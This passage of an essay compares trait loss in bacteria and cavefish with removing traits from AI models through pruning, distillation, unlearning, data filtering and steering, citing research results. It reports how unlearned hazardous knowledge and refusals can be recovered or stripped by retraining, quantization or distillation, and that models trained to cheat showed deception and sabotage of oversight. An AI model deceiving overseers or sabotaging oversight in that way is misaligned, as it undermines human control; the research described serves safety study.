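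Biologists noticed these losses partly because they were so fast, but most unused abilities in Lenski's bacteria have lasted much longer. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, measured how well the evolved bacteria grew on other foods. After 20,000 generations, growth had improved in 165 cases and declined in 99. By 50,000 generations, more than 20 years into the experiment, declines outnumbered improvements by 167 to 119. The excess came mostly from populations whose DNA repair had broken down and whose mutation rate had risen about a hundredfold. In the other populations, improvements still outnumbered declines. An unused ability can evidently survive for tens of thousands of generations if losing it brings no advantage and the mutation rate is normal.

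### How developers shrink a model

AI developers can skip both the wait and the spread. Their most drastic routine changes are distillation and pruning.

In distillation, the large model is the teacher and the small one the student. Both read the same text, and at each point both assign a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm measures how far apart they are, usually with

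Σ p ln(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the teacher gives three possible words probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent and the student gives them 50, 25 and 25, the result is about 0.1. It is zero only if the two agree exactly. The algorithm then adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over billions of tokens. A developer who has no access to the teacher's probabilities can train the student on answers that the teacher has written.

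The student model learns to match the teacher model only on texts the developer has chosen. If these are all computer programs, the teacher's sense of humour hardly affects the student's score, and a student with little spare capacity may never acquire it.

Pruning starts from the large model itself. In 2024, NVIDIA used it to produce its Minitron models from Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15 billion weights. Its researchers ran a small set of sample texts through the model and measured how strongly each part responded, including neurons and attention heads, which pass information between tokens. They then deleted the parts that responded most weakly. This damages a model, so they retrained what was left by distillation, with the original as the teacher.

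The resulting models had about 8 billion and 4 billion weights. Retraining took 94 billion tokens per model, which NVIDIA estimated was up to 40 times fewer than training a model of that size from scratch would take. NVIDIA reported that the 8-billion-weight version performed about as well as other companies' models of similar size, such as Llama 3 8B. Such comparisons cover only the abilities that standard tests measure. The ranking may also undervalue parts of the network that matter only in situations absent from the sample texts.

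The computing time for this is easy to estimate. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, three times as many as running the model, and the teacher must run as well. For the 8-billion-weight student the total is about

6 × 8 billion × 94 billion + 2 × 15 billion × 94 billion

or 7 × 10²¹ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, 256 chips need about 20 hours. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that costs around $10,000. The estimate leaves out failed attempts and the search for the best shape of the smaller network, but it shows that the retraining itself can fit into a day.

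NVIDIA used the same approach in 2025 for Nemotron Nano 2. It trained a 12-billion-weight model on 20 trillion tokens, then cut it to 9 billion weights so that it could handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens on a single chip with 22 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA decided how much to cut based on the memory of a chip that customers could afford, not on any measurement showing that the missing weights were useless.

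Fine-tuning can remove a specific trait even faster, because it doesn't change the model's size. Huang and colleagues completed safety training in only minutes, and training a model to stop refusing harmful requests is the same kind of task. But a model that no longer shows a trait may still contain remnants of it.

### Genomes that people have cut down

Deliberate changes to AI systems could be fast because people design them, or because software is easy to edit. Engineered bacteria help separate these explanations, since people design the bacteria but the bacteria still have to grow.

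Deleting a known gene is quick. A laboratory can remove the ribose genes from *E. coli* in about a week, whereas Lenski's populations took 300 days to lose them. The deletion doesn't have to benefit the bacteria, and the laboratory can make several deletions one after another. In 2006 György Pósfai and colleagues reported deleting up to 15 percent of the genome from strains of *E. coli*. They chose DNA that seemed dispensable, including transposable elements like the one that had made ribose loss so frequent. The strains grew well and were in some ways better suited to laboratory work than their ancestor.

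Larger deletions have caused more problems. A Japanese group had deleted almost 30 percent of the *E. coli* genome a year earlier, and the bacteria grew more slowly and changed shape.

The most ambitious project of this kind set out to build a cell with as few genes as possible. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States started with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that already has a small genome. In 2010 they made a working synthetic copy of its genome, which had 901 genes. They then designed a much smaller version based on what biologists knew about each gene and on experiments that showed which genes the cell could do without, but this version failed to produce a living cell.

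The researchers' mistake was to divide genes too sharply into essential and dispensable ones. In better experiments, they broke genes by inserting DNA at random places and found many that a cell can survive without but needs to grow well. Other genes came in pairs that did the same job, so each looked dispensable, but the cell died if it lost both. In 2016, after three rounds of designing, building and testing, the researchers reported a living cell, JCVI-syn3.0, with 473 genes. They did not yet know what 149 of those genes did.

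Removing these 428 genes took about six years from the first synthetic cell, although the team spent part of that time improving its methods. Natural populations of bacteria have lost comparable numbers of genes over millions of years. Design alone therefore made the loss far faster.

Design can remove traits even faster on digital hardware, because failed attempts take little time and are easy to undo. To test a genome, the Venter team had to synthesise the DNA, assemble it, transplant it into another cell and wait for a colony to grow. A developer can delete part of a network, run the result within minutes, and return to the original file if it fails.

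Retraining widens the gap further. JCVI-syn3.0 divides about every three hours, whereas the 901-gene cell needs about one. In 2023 Jay Lennon and colleagues at Indiana University reported that a close relative of the minimal cell had lost more than half of its fitness when its genome was cut down. As it evolved, it regained the lost fitness in 2,000 generations, or about 300 days. Retraining repairs a pruned network in much the same way, but takes only about a day for a model the size of Minitron.

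Developers still need to know what they are removing from a model, though. Nobody can list the function of every weight in a large model, and a network may have two parts that do the same job. A test that deletes one part at a time would then miss the importance of both, as it did in the bacteria. Quick trials partly make up for this lack of knowledge, provided that the developer tests for the right things.

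### Human delays

Twenty hours of retraining is only part of the time that a firm needs. It first has to decide that the trait should go, then test the new model and move users over to it. If the first attempt breaks something else, it must retrain and test again. The total is

D + n(R + T) + M

where D is the time to decide, n the number of attempts, R the time to retrain, T the time to test and M the time to move users to the new model.

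Suppose a firm takes 60 days to decide on a change, one day to retrain, 14 days to test and 30 days to move its users. If it has to retrain and test three times before it succeeds, the change takes 135 days, about as long as a variant with a 1 percent advantage needs to spread among bacteria. Retraining accounts for only three of those days, so faster chips would hardly help. The firm would save much more time by automating its tests or letting software make the decision, though letting software decide would give fewer people a chance to object.

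The move can also remain incomplete, because some business customers keep an old version they have built products around, and people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them indefinitely. The transmission term is only as large as the share of all users who switch. If a vendor serves 60 percent of all users and a quarter of those users keep the old model, the average falls by 0.45 instead of 0.6.

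These delays give people time to notice a planned removal and argue about it. They don't get that time when a trait disappears by accident during pruning or distillation. The firm has already decided to release a cheaper model, and its tests may not cover the missing trait, so the loss doesn't delay the release.

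## How much of a removed trait remains?

A blind Mexican tetra still carries most of the genes that its sighted relatives use to see. *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles* reports a search of the genomes of 47 fish from four caves for genes that mutations had probably disabled. The search found such mutations in only four known vision genes. Rétaux and Casane mention unusually many mutations in other vision genes, those for light-sensitive pigments, but *Pax6*, a gene that helps to start eye development, is identical in cave and surface fish.

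Some other cavefishes have lost more. *Contrasting Gene Decay in Subterranean Vertebrates* reports that many of their vision genes are broken but very few of their pigmentation genes are, probably because breaking most pigmentation genes would harm other parts of the body.

In embryos of the blind cave tetra, the lens of the developing eye soon starts to die, and the rest of the eye stops growing and sinks into the head. In 2000 the biologists Yoshiyuki Yamamoto and William Jeffery transplanted lenses from surface fish into cavefish embryos, and a large eye developed around the new lens. Richard Borowsky reported in 2008 that when he crossed blind fish from different caves, some of the young could see. The two populations had lost their sight through partly different genes, so each parent could supply working versions of genes that were defective in the other.

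Unused genes break slowly because each is a small target for mutation. Changes that don't affect fitness take over a population at the same rate as they arise in a single gene copy. Population size doesn't affect this rate, because a larger population produces more changes but each is proportionally less likely to spread. At one mutation per 100 million DNA letters per generation, roughly the human rate, a gene of 1,000 letters collects about one change in 100,000 generations, and many changes are harmless. Several studies suggest that the tetra settled in its caves during the Late Pleistocene, which began about 130,000 years ago, so most of its vision genes have probably not had time to break.

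A broken gene takes far longer to disappear. After t generations, the share of its letters that have never changed is about

e^(−ut)

where u is the mutation rate per letter. At the rate above, half the letters are still unchanged after 69 million generations. A single mutation could delete the whole gene, but in most animals a few thousand useless letters use too little energy for selection to act on, so the deletion would have to spread by chance.

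### Suppression, deletion and exclusion

A developer can remove a trait from an AI system at three depths. Suppression stops the model from showing the trait but leaves the information that produces it in the weights. Training a model to refuse certain requests works largely this way. Deletion erases that information from the weights after the model has learned it. Exclusion keeps the model from learning the trait, for instance by leaving the relevant text out of its training data.

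Ordinary tests can't tell these apart, because a model that hides an answer and a model that never knew it can score equally badly. Researchers therefore retrain the model briefly and measure how much of the ability returns. One way to express the result is a recovery score:

(accuracy after retraining − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of a set of four-choice questions correctly at first, 25 percent after unlearning, and 69 percent after retraining. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the score is (69 − 25) / (80 − 25), or 0.8, which means most of the knowledge was still there after unlearning. Without subtracting chance, the score would be 69 / 80, or 0.86, and a model that had forgotten everything would still score 25 / 80, or 0.31.

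### What unlearning leaves behind

A high score is evidence of residue only if the retraining did not itself teach the answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) therefore used facts that are hard to infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest, which it could only guess if it had really lost them.

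They tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the unwanted facts while continuing it on other text. RMU scrambles the network's internal activity on the unwanted subject. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. If the original model scored 80 percent on four-choice questions, a ratio of at least 88 percent corresponds to a recovery score of at least 0.83.

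Retraining brought back much of the model's knowledge of the dates even when the unlearning method, RMU, was applied strongly enough to cut the model's accuracy on other material to 25 percent.

The result was different for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning and then removed. With gradient difference and with wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35 percent of the original accuracy. That is close to guessing, since a model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31 percent after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse, but they tested only one dataset of this kind. If they are right, removing habits from post-training, such as refusals, may leave less behind than removing knowledge from pretraining.

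Two years later, residue is still a problem for unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites the 88 percent figure and describes the mechanism as poorly understood. One newer method, *RepSelect* (2026), is designed to avoid the changes that retraining most easily reverses, and it counts knowledge as forgotten only if attempts to recover it fail.

Knowledge removed from a model sometimes comes back without retraining. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), many unlearning methods that pass when tested on single questions fail when the model also receives earlier dialogue or a prompt to correct itself. Stronger unlearning helped but made the model's answers worse. The evaluation covered only two mid-sized models and multiple-choice questions.

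### Knowledge that returns through rounding

A company may also bring back removed knowledge by accident when it compresses a model. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory, by rounding it to the nearest of a small number of evenly spaced values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the distance between these values as

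largest weight / 2^(bits − 1)

where "largest" ignores the sign. They use an example in which the largest weight is 200, far more than in a real model. The distance is then 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. If unlearning has moved a weight from 30 to 32, rounding to 4 bits turns both numbers into 25, and the effect of the unlearning on that weight is gone. With 8 bits they become about 29.7 and 31.3, so the change survives.

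Zhang and colleagues tested whether rounding a model's weights brings back unlearned knowledge, using models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and then unlearned them. Methods that also protected the model's other abilities left an average of 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. With pure gradient ascent, which only reverses training on the unwanted text, the knowledge did not return at 4 bits, but the method had also destroyed the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

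This happens because developers unlearn with small steps to keep the rest of the model working, and rounding erases the small changes that result. Zhang and colleagues tried larger steps, restricted to the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge. In one of their Harry Potter models, this cut word-for-word recall after 4-bit rounding from 17.9 to zero, but the model's score on a test of general facts also fell to zero. Larger changes may not be enough to withstand retraining, since *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that which weights move matters more than how far they move overall.

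### Distilling into a fresh network

A network can keep traces of an ability even when its outputs no longer show it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with small networks of 100 million weights. They trained one network on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual network to imitate the English-only one until the two gave nearly identical outputs on text in both languages. When they later taught Korean to both, the formerly bilingual network learned it much faster.

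Lee and colleagues also trained a new network, with random starting weights, to imitate the same English-only network. Unlike the bilingual network, it later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only network did. The new network and the bilingual one had learned to produce the same outputs, but only the bilingual one had Korean left in its weights. An experiment with arithmetic, in which multiplication and division were the unwanted abilities, gave the same pattern.

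Developers rarely have a model that never learned the unwanted ability, so Lee and colleagues also suppressed the ability with an existing unlearning method and then trained a randomly initialized network, the student, to imitate the suppressed model, its teacher. When retrained, the students regained the ability much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a network that had never seen the material. The benefit was smaller when the teacher was poor. In arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8 percent of the unwanted problems and only 62 percent of the wanted ones, and its student regained the ability faster than the students of better teachers.

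Distilling into a completely random network takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues therefore also damaged the old network partially and repaired it by distillation. They replaced each weight w with

(1 − α)w + αβn

where n is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α controls how much of the old weight disappears. A larger α left less residue but required more repair. At its strongest setting, the method resisted retraining as well as a network trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

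The result was weaker when the method was used to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model. The knowledge became harder to regain, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88 points on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as its original training did. A company that already planned to distil a cheaper model would be paying for much of this training anyway.

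### Leaving the material out of pretraining

Keeping knowledge out of the training data avoids the problem of finding it in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about biology that might be relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

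O'Brien and colleagues then measured how well the models resisted further training on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly disabled those safeguards, but it had no such effect on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens, about 0.05 percent of the original training, isn't very much in absolute terms. The filtered models could also answer questions about the missing facts when given a text that contained them.

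Rathi and Radford (2026) reported a stronger result in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, in which they removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Harmless documents often contain some unwanted material, and models can learn from it. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short phrases scattered through English pages.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, while their results in subjects outside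 biology and medicine hardly changed.

Among the largest models tested, one trained without the medical tokens needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had unlearned medicine through RMU. This gap widened as the models grew. Still, every kind of model needed proportionally less retraining as it got larger, so removal may be less durable in a leading commercial model than in these small ones.

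*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with active suppression of the unwanted subject during pretraining. At every size tested, the combination more than doubled measured resistance to later training on the subject, compared with filtering alone or RMU.

Even a filtered model isn't completely blank. A simple classifier using the internal activity of Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medical words from others almost as well as one using an unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford think the filtered models had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The models had much more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

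These experiments removed knowledge, whereas the argument about costly traits is mostly about dispositions such as playfulness and restraint. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering has worked much less well on dispositions. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained with it. They suggest that filtering works better on precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, and dispositions don't depend on it. A developer who wanted a model without a sense of humour would have trouble deciding which documents to leave out.

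### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering the training text may not stop distillation from passing on a trait. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can acquire a trait from unrelated text, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. Researchers told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They trained a student on these lists, which never mentioned cats, and the student sometimes became fond of cats too.

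This happens most reliably if teacher and student come from the same original model. A simplified calculation shows why. Let d be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. The teacher's outputs then differ from those of the original model by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that starts from the original model and takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes its weights by

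ηJᵀJd

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The inner product of this change with d is η‖Jd‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, or not at all, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting weights has a different table, so the calculation no longer guarantees this.

Researchers disagree about whether a shared start is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer without it, but much less. They gave teachers a preference for a particular animal and trained students on numbers the teachers generated. They counted how many students preferred the animal more strongly than every student in a control group whose teachers had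 no such preference. Most of the models were versions of Pythia, a small open model with 160 million weights.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16 | 1.9 |
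| Different starting weights and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

In the OLMo models, the median increase in the probability that the student names the animal fell less steeply, from 9.6 points with the same model to 2.5 with different starting weights and training text. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all of a student's weights, which is evidence that the effect doesn't depend on LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights.

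Much of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers of the same frequencies, students kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. A person reading the lists would be unlikely to notice anything in either case.

A firm that wants to remove a trait runs the greatest risk of leaving it in place if it only filters the teacher's text and doesn't change the teacher. Deleting every joke from the training examples may not remove a sense of humour from a student that started as a copy of the teacher. A pruned model such as Minitron starts with weights taken from its teacher, so it may also keep the trait, though these experiments didn't test pruned students. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits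 too, which a firm can miss if it checks only for the original one.

The risk is much smaller for a student with fresh random weights, as in the first experiments of Lee and colleagues. The risk also depends on whether the teacher still has the trait. In the subliminal learning experiments, the teacher's preference was active while it produced the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that removing a single direction from the teacher's internal activity while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Suppressing a trait thoroughly in the teacher before distillation should therefore help, even if some residue remains in the teacher's weights.

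### Comparison with cavefish

Suppression and most current unlearning leave more of a trait than evolution leaves in an old cave lineage with many broken vision genes. Deeb and Roger needed only 628 questions to recover most of what a model had supposedly unlearned. A fish with dozens of broken vision genes would need working copies from elsewhere to regain its sight. The Mexican tetra is closer to a suppressed model, since most of its vision genes still work and a transplanted lens can restore much of the eye. But mutations will keep breaking the tetra's unused genes, while a suppressed ability will be as easy to recover from a stored model in ten years as it is today.

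Careful filtering of training data and distillation from a well-suppressed teacher into a randomly initialised network both leave less of a trait than evolution does. The new network never had the ability, so it contains nothing like a broken gene or an eye that forms and then dies. A partly randomised network retains an intermediate amount, depending on how much of the old weights the developer keeps.

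This ranking applies to knowledge and skills, which researchers can test with questions that have right answers. To test for playfulness or restraint, they would first have to agree on what counts as recovery. Filtering out toxic text has had poor results, which suggests that a disposition may be harder to exclude than a set of facts.

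## Can one trait be removed without damaging others?

A gene that helps build an eye usually affects other traits too, which biologists call pleiotropy. *Pax6*, which is identical in cave and surface fish, also helps the brain and pancreas develop, so a fish that lost it would die young despite saving energy on its eyes. Selection acts on the sum of a mutation's effects. If a mutation helps a cavefish by 1 percent by shrinking its eyes but harms it by 5 percent by deforming its jaw, its carriers are about 4 percent worse off, and the eyes persist even though the fish has no use for them. The combined effects can also favor losing a trait. In 2009 Yamamoto, Jeffery and colleagues reported that a signal that enlarges the jaw and adds taste buds in cavefish embryos also contributes to the death of the lens. The fish may have lost their eyes partly as a side effect of getting better at finding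 food in the dark.

Traits in a neural network also share machinery, because each neuron takes part in many patterns. Changing one trait can therefore change others. Selection acts on the sum of all these effects, while a firm responds only to the ones it measures, at least until customers notice the rest.

### Losses that average scores hide

Early evidence came from image recognition. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained networks to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard test collection, and deleted some of the weights during training. They trained 30 networks for each setting to separate real effects from chance. Deleting half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7 to 75.9 percent. But in 170 categories the change differed significantly from the average change, and the categories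 that did worse lost far more than the others gained.

Average accuracy barely reflects such losses because each category makes up only a thousandth of the test. If accuracy falls by 40 points in ten categories, the average falls by 0.4 points. The photographs on which pruned and intact networks disagreed were mostly difficult. Even the intact network classified only about 40 percent of a sample of them correctly. People who inspected these photographs judged that a fifth had a wrong or inadequate label, so pruning did not always remove a useful ability.

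Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned six language models with up to 33 billion weights to find which abilities the models lost first. The researchers used trivia questions without supporting text to test recall of facts from pretraining, and other tasks that could be solved from the prompt alone, for instance by working out a rule from examples. Recall deteriorated noticeably once more than 30 percent of the weights were removed, but the models could still learn from the prompt after losing 60 percent.

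The order was different in newer tests. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets and found that factual knowledge survived best, while multi-step reasoning and performance in other languages declined more. The tested models included a later Minitron, which NVIDIA made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and retraining the rest by distillation.

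| Test | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Minitron with half the layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 61.4 | 60.9 |
| General knowledge in several languages | 56.0 | 42.8 |
| School mathematics | 76.8 | 30.0 |
| Questions that invite social stereotypes | 79.2 | 44.0 |

A developer who checked only the first row would have concluded that half the layers were superfluous.

The disagreement about factual knowledge may come partly from the form of the questions. Von Rad and colleagues used multiple choice, whereas Jin and colleagues had their models produce the answers. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same questions in both forms before and after removing half of its weights. Its accuracy at producing answers fell by 1.1 points in English and by 21.3 points in Swahili. For 39 percent of the Swahili questions that the original model had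 answered correctly in both forms, the pruned model could still pick the right option but could no longer produce the answer.

In many cases, pruning had only lowered the correct answer in the model's ranking of possible outputs. When Wen and colleagues asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one answered "the 15th century", but the first token of the correct answer still ranked third. Adding one example to the prompt reduced the gap between the two models in Swahili from 23.5 to 5.5 points. Answers were harder to recover in Bengali and Telugu, where ten random attempts per question recovered only 12 percent of the missed answers, compared with 59 percent in Swahili.

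### Why the sample text matters

The sample text that guides pruning is usually English. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, tested what happens to Lithuanian. They used a method called REAP, which deletes whole experts from mixture-of-experts models. Each expert gets the score

average of (g × ‖f‖)

where g is the weight that the router gives the expert for a token, ‖f‖ is the size of the expert's output, and the average runs over the sample tokens that the router sends to it. REAP deletes the experts with the lowest scores in each layer. An expert that receives no tokens from the sample scores zero and goes first, however much some other kind of text depends on it.

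Rasymas and Kvedaras removed a quarter of the experts from four models, using English text to choose which ones. Reading comprehension fell by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 points in Lithuanian. One model's accuracy fell by one point in English, to 93.3 percent, but from 89.9 to 22.3 percent in Lithuanian, which is no better than guessing among four options.

The researchers then repeated the pruning with Lithuanian sample text. The average gap between the Lithuanian and English losses shrank from 23.5 points to 3, and English comprehension was no worse than after pruning with English text. REAP kept 90 to 94 percent of the same experts with either text, so a small number of experts accounted for most of the difference. In the models' last layers, 55 to 72 percent of the traffic from Lithuanian text went to just eight experts, and pruning with English text removed some of them.

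Better sample text can't make up for every loss of capacity. When Rasymas and Kvedaras removed half the experts, Lithuanian comprehension fell by 6 to 15 points even with Lithuanian text. English text doesn't always do so much harm, however. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that English text worked about as well as other sample text across seven languages when pruning was moderate, but not when it was aggressive. Lithuanian may be more vulnerable because it is rare online, making up 0.17 percent of a recent large collection of web pages, compared with 42.6 percent for English.

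The same reasoning applies to traits other than languages. Pruning favours traits used in the sample text, retraining repairs those used in the training text, and the developer's tests detect only the kinds of damage they were designed to measure. A trait absent from all three can still survive if it depends on the same parts of the model as a trait that is present, as most of the model's Lithuanian evidently did with English.

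### Confidence and values

A test of accuracy also gives little information about how well a model judges its own reliability. Researchers measure this by grouping answers according to the model's confidence and calculating

Σ (k / n) |accuracy − confidence|

where k is the number of answers in a group and n the total. A model that is 90 percent confident of every answer but right only 70 percent of the time has an error of 0.2. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five models. They found that this error could change considerably while accuracy stayed stable.

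Distillation can make a student model overconfident even as it becomes more accurate. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a form of distillation in which the student writes answers and the teacher corrects them. They traced the overconfidence to extra information that the teacher sees during training but the student won't have in use. The student learns to sound as sure as the teacher. To fix this, they estimated from repeated attempts how often the student is right, and trained it to report that figure instead.

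Rounding weights to fewer bits can also change a model's answers without much effect on its average score. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes two earlier studies. In one, 5 to 13.6 percent of answers switched between right and wrong, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percent. In the other, up to 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased. The paper also notes that the answers most likely to switch were those the model had been uncertain about.

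A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can disappear in the same way. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made student models better at those tasks but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The students had learned to refuse before the distillation, and the new training gave them no practice at refusing.

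The direction of such changes is hard to predict. According to *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32 percent of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5 percent for ordinary models. But they were better at protecting private information, leaking it in 50 percent of cases instead of 97 percent in one extraction test.

### When narrow training changes general conduct

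Training can change a disposition by accident even if the developer doesn't shrink the model. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which the requests presented the flawed code as material for a security course. Most of the effect disappeared, so the cause was less the code itself than what it implied about its writer's intentions.

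In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate features. They looked for features that had become more active after the harmful training, then strengthened or weakened them. They named the most influential one "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the retrained versions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*,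 Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features with similar effects in four open-weight models.

The change may be broad because a training algorithm can find a broad solution more easily than a narrow one, an explanation that *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes to Soligo and colleagues. A model trained on many stories about villains can already represent a malicious character, and a small shift towards this character accounts for all 6,000 flawed programs. Learning to write flawed code while otherwise behaving well would require a more specific change.

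A firm that trains its model in one profitable bad habit could therefore weaken the model's restraint in general. The evidence for this is weaker under realistic conditions. Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment, in models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. Bad examples written by people had a broad effect only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the retrained model had become slightly incoherent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

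It is also unclear how permanent the change is. In models trained on flawed code, Wang and colleagues reversed it completely with 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* at first found equally fast recovery, but traced most of it to differences in response length. Once the lengths matched, training could repeatedly switch the models between good and bad conduct.

### Side effects of changing one disposition

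In the same year, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which make it possible to adjust a disposition more directly. A persona vector is the average internal activity of a model when it shows a trait, minus the average when it doesn't. Adding

c × v

to the model's activity, where v is the vector and c the chosen strength, makes the trait stronger, and subtracting it makes the trait weaker. This is called steering. Chen and colleagues also found a use for it during fine-tuning on data that would teach a bad trait. If the developer supplies the trait by adding the vector, the weights have less reason to learn it, and the developer can take the vector away afterwards.

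Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this second use for side effects. They trained three models on data that taught them to make things up, with and without the vector for that trait. In Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest steering hardly prevented the trait, which still scored 94.6 percent. Yet the share of attacks that succeeded in a test with harmful requests fell from 61 to 22 percent. Steering against flattery had small effects on safety that differed between tests. General knowledge scores changed little in either case, so they could not be used to detect the effect on the models' refusals.

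The large change was an improvement, but steering may only have prevented damage that the training itself would have caused. Without steering, the models trained to make things up were much easier to attack than those trained to flatter. Tang, Murillo and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such links on a larger scale. They defined 67 behaviours and found directions that reliably changed 47 to 52 of them in each of three models. After each adjustment, another model rated all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points.

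How two behaviours affect each other often depends on which one the developer adjusts. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Comparing the directions of the two steering vectors can't predict this difference, because the comparison gives the same result in either order. Ong and colleagues made better predictions by modelling how a change travels through the network's layers. For the large side effects they flagged, they correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become stronger or weaker in 68 to 78 percent of cases.

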